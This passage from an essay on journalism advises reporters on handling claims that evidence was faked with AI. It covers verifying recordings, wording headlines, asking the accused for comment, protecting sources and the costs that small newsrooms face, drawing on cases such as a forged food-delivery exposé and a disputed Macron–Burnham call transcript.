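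The companies were right, because the only evidence for the story was an invented employee with a forged badge and a forged document. A reporter for the newsletter Hard Reset had received the same document, and Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes that reporter as saying the allegations were fabricated and that the forger hoped a journalist would publish a libelous story. Exposing the forgery left no reason to believe this accusation, though it can't prove that no delivery company has ever scored its drivers this way.

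Many people believed the post because delivery companies have a poor record. Newton mentions DoorDash's treatment of drivers' tips and a secret Uber tool for avoiding law enforcement. Such a record makes a new allegation more likely to be true, but it also makes a company an attractive target for forgers, because people are ready to believe the story. Reporters have to investigate a denial as they would any other claim. A reporter who dismissed these denials as routine corporate evasion would have published a false story, and simply accepting them would have left no reason to look at the badge.

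### How to report a claim that AI made the evidence

A reporter who receives such a denial should ask which part of the evidence the accused says is false and what supports that claim. The accused might mean that they never had the conversation, that someone changed a few words, or that the words are real but misleading. When Ingrassia's lawyer said the texts might be fake but were satire if real, Deseret News printed both claims, so readers could see that the lawyer had not said the texts were forged.

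Some denials contain a fact that others can check. In late November 2026, an anonymous account published a supposed transcript of an October 16 call in which President Emmanuel Macron and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to prolong the war in Ukraine. Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors over it. Macron's office said only that the document was obviously fake news. The British government said that the two leaders did not speak that day and that it publishes its summaries of such calls online.

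The British answer is better because a phone log or a witness could contradict it. The lack of a published summary is weaker support, since a government planning something secret would be very unlikely to publish one.

Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026) is a good example of how to report an unsettled dispute. Its headline attributes the word "fake" to the two governments. The article says that the transcript has no identified source, that nobody has explained why the original is in Japanese, and that the account that published it has published nothing else. Readers can see how weak the evidence for the transcript is without taking either government's word for it.

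A headline such as "Mayor says bribery tape is AI fake" is accurate, but it repeats the mayor's claim to many people who will never read the article. If reporters have confirmed the tape, "Mayor disputes bribery tape that two witnesses confirm" represents the evidence more fairly. If they have not confirmed it, they should say so in the headline.

Reporters should also tell readers what they checked. Alex Burns, a senior editor at Politico, told the Associated Press that "the burden is always on us" to show why the material is authentic. A useful account includes the tests, who did them, and what remains unknown. The BBC, for instance, said it did not know who had leaked Hasina's call.

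Asking the accused for comment can settle whether evidence is real. When officials accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to a group chat about military strikes, the National Security Council confirmed that the chat was real. Asking also gives a newspaper some legal protection. Trump denied writing a letter to Epstein that bore his name, and sued the Wall Street Journal over its report on the letter. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2026. In the ruling, quoted in TheWrap's *Judge Dismisses Trump’s Lawsuit Against the Wall Street Journal*, the judge counted the newspaper's requests for comment and the denial it printed as evidence that it had tried to investigate.

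Congress had meanwhile obtained the letter from Epstein's estate and published it. The judge still declined to decide at that stage whether Trump had written it, according to NPR's *Judge dismisses Trump's $10B lawsuit over the Wall Street Journal's Epstein reporting* (2026). The estate's records show where the letter came from, but showing who wrote it takes other evidence, so a careful article would treat the letter's source and its authorship separately.

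Most of this advice is professional judgment. Researchers have directly tested only one part of it. In the American experiment, a bare statement that evidence existed seemed to cancel the small gain from a false denial. Nobody seems to have tested whether a detailed account of the checks works better, or whether it works better in the first article than after the denial. An early account might prepare readers for the excuse, or it might make them think of AI when the accused had not mentioned it.

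The advice on headlines has only indirect support. In the experiment with the bribed official, a general warning about deepfakes worked almost as well as a specific one, so repeating the word "deepfake" in a headline could help the liar. But that warning was shown just before a video, and no experiment has compared the two headlines about the mayor. Asking which part is false is also untested on audiences, although it takes little effort and gives reporters something to check.

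### The costs of checking and explaining

The evidence that would best convince readers can also expose the source. If an article says that two members of a six-person chat confirmed it, the accused has only five others to suspect. A provenance record carries a similar risk, and the sound of a recording may too. The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026 that an Iranian newspaper had explained the lack of audio from the country's supreme leader by saying that a room's acoustics and the hum of the electricity grid could reveal where and when he was recorded. An employer might therefore be able to use this hum, which helped Earshot check Hasina's call, to find out who was in the room.

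As a compromise, reporters can let outside experts examine the original in confidence and publish only the experts' conclusions. Bloomberg had four independent experts review its methods for the Epstein emails. Readers have to trust the experts instead of checking for themselves, but that seems better than losing the source. Reporters should agree with a source in advance on what they may disclose, because a denial may pressure them into revealing details they can't take back.

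Small newsrooms have fewer of these options. In interviews summarized in *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said that such work once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now require costly software. The BBC has closed its social media investigations unit. But forging a voice is cheap. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* cites Farid's 2024 estimate that a minute of someone's speech and a $5 monthly subscription could be enough. Local officials are therefore possible targets, and local reporters would have to check whether the recordings are real.

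Some of the best checks are free, such as calling a second participant or asking for the original file. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* reports that the Associated Press's fact-checkers still rely on standard verification tools, reverse image searches and experts, although old clues such as extra fingers have disappeared. A small newspaper is probably better served by one good witness than by three detectors. It may still need outside help with an anonymous recording that has no witnesses, and WITNESS's experts cannot take every case.

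Checking also takes time, which forgers can waste on purpose. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that the food-delivery hoax took time away from real leads. Delay can also help a guilty politician in the last week of a campaign. But rushing can lead to mistakes. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza in October 2023, news organizations studied the same footage and reached conflicting conclusions, and several later amended or qualified their work.

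A newsroom can sometimes publish in stages. If two people independently describe a meeting, it can report what they say and hold back the recording until an examiner has finished checking it. This is reasonable only if the witnesses' accounts would support the story without the recording. Publishing a doubtful recording with a note that checks are continuing is much riskier, because people may keep judging someone by a video even after they accept that it is fake.

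Some readers will distrust the outlet whatever it does. Another witness will hardly sway a loyal supporter of the accused, and a newspaper's assurance that it has checked is even less likely to. Evidence from someone the supporter already trusts may work better. If the accused is a politician, that could be a party colleague who was in the room or a sympathetic news outlet that has examined the same recording. Reporters could therefore offer the recording to rival outlets once the source agrees, even though they would lose part of their exclusive.
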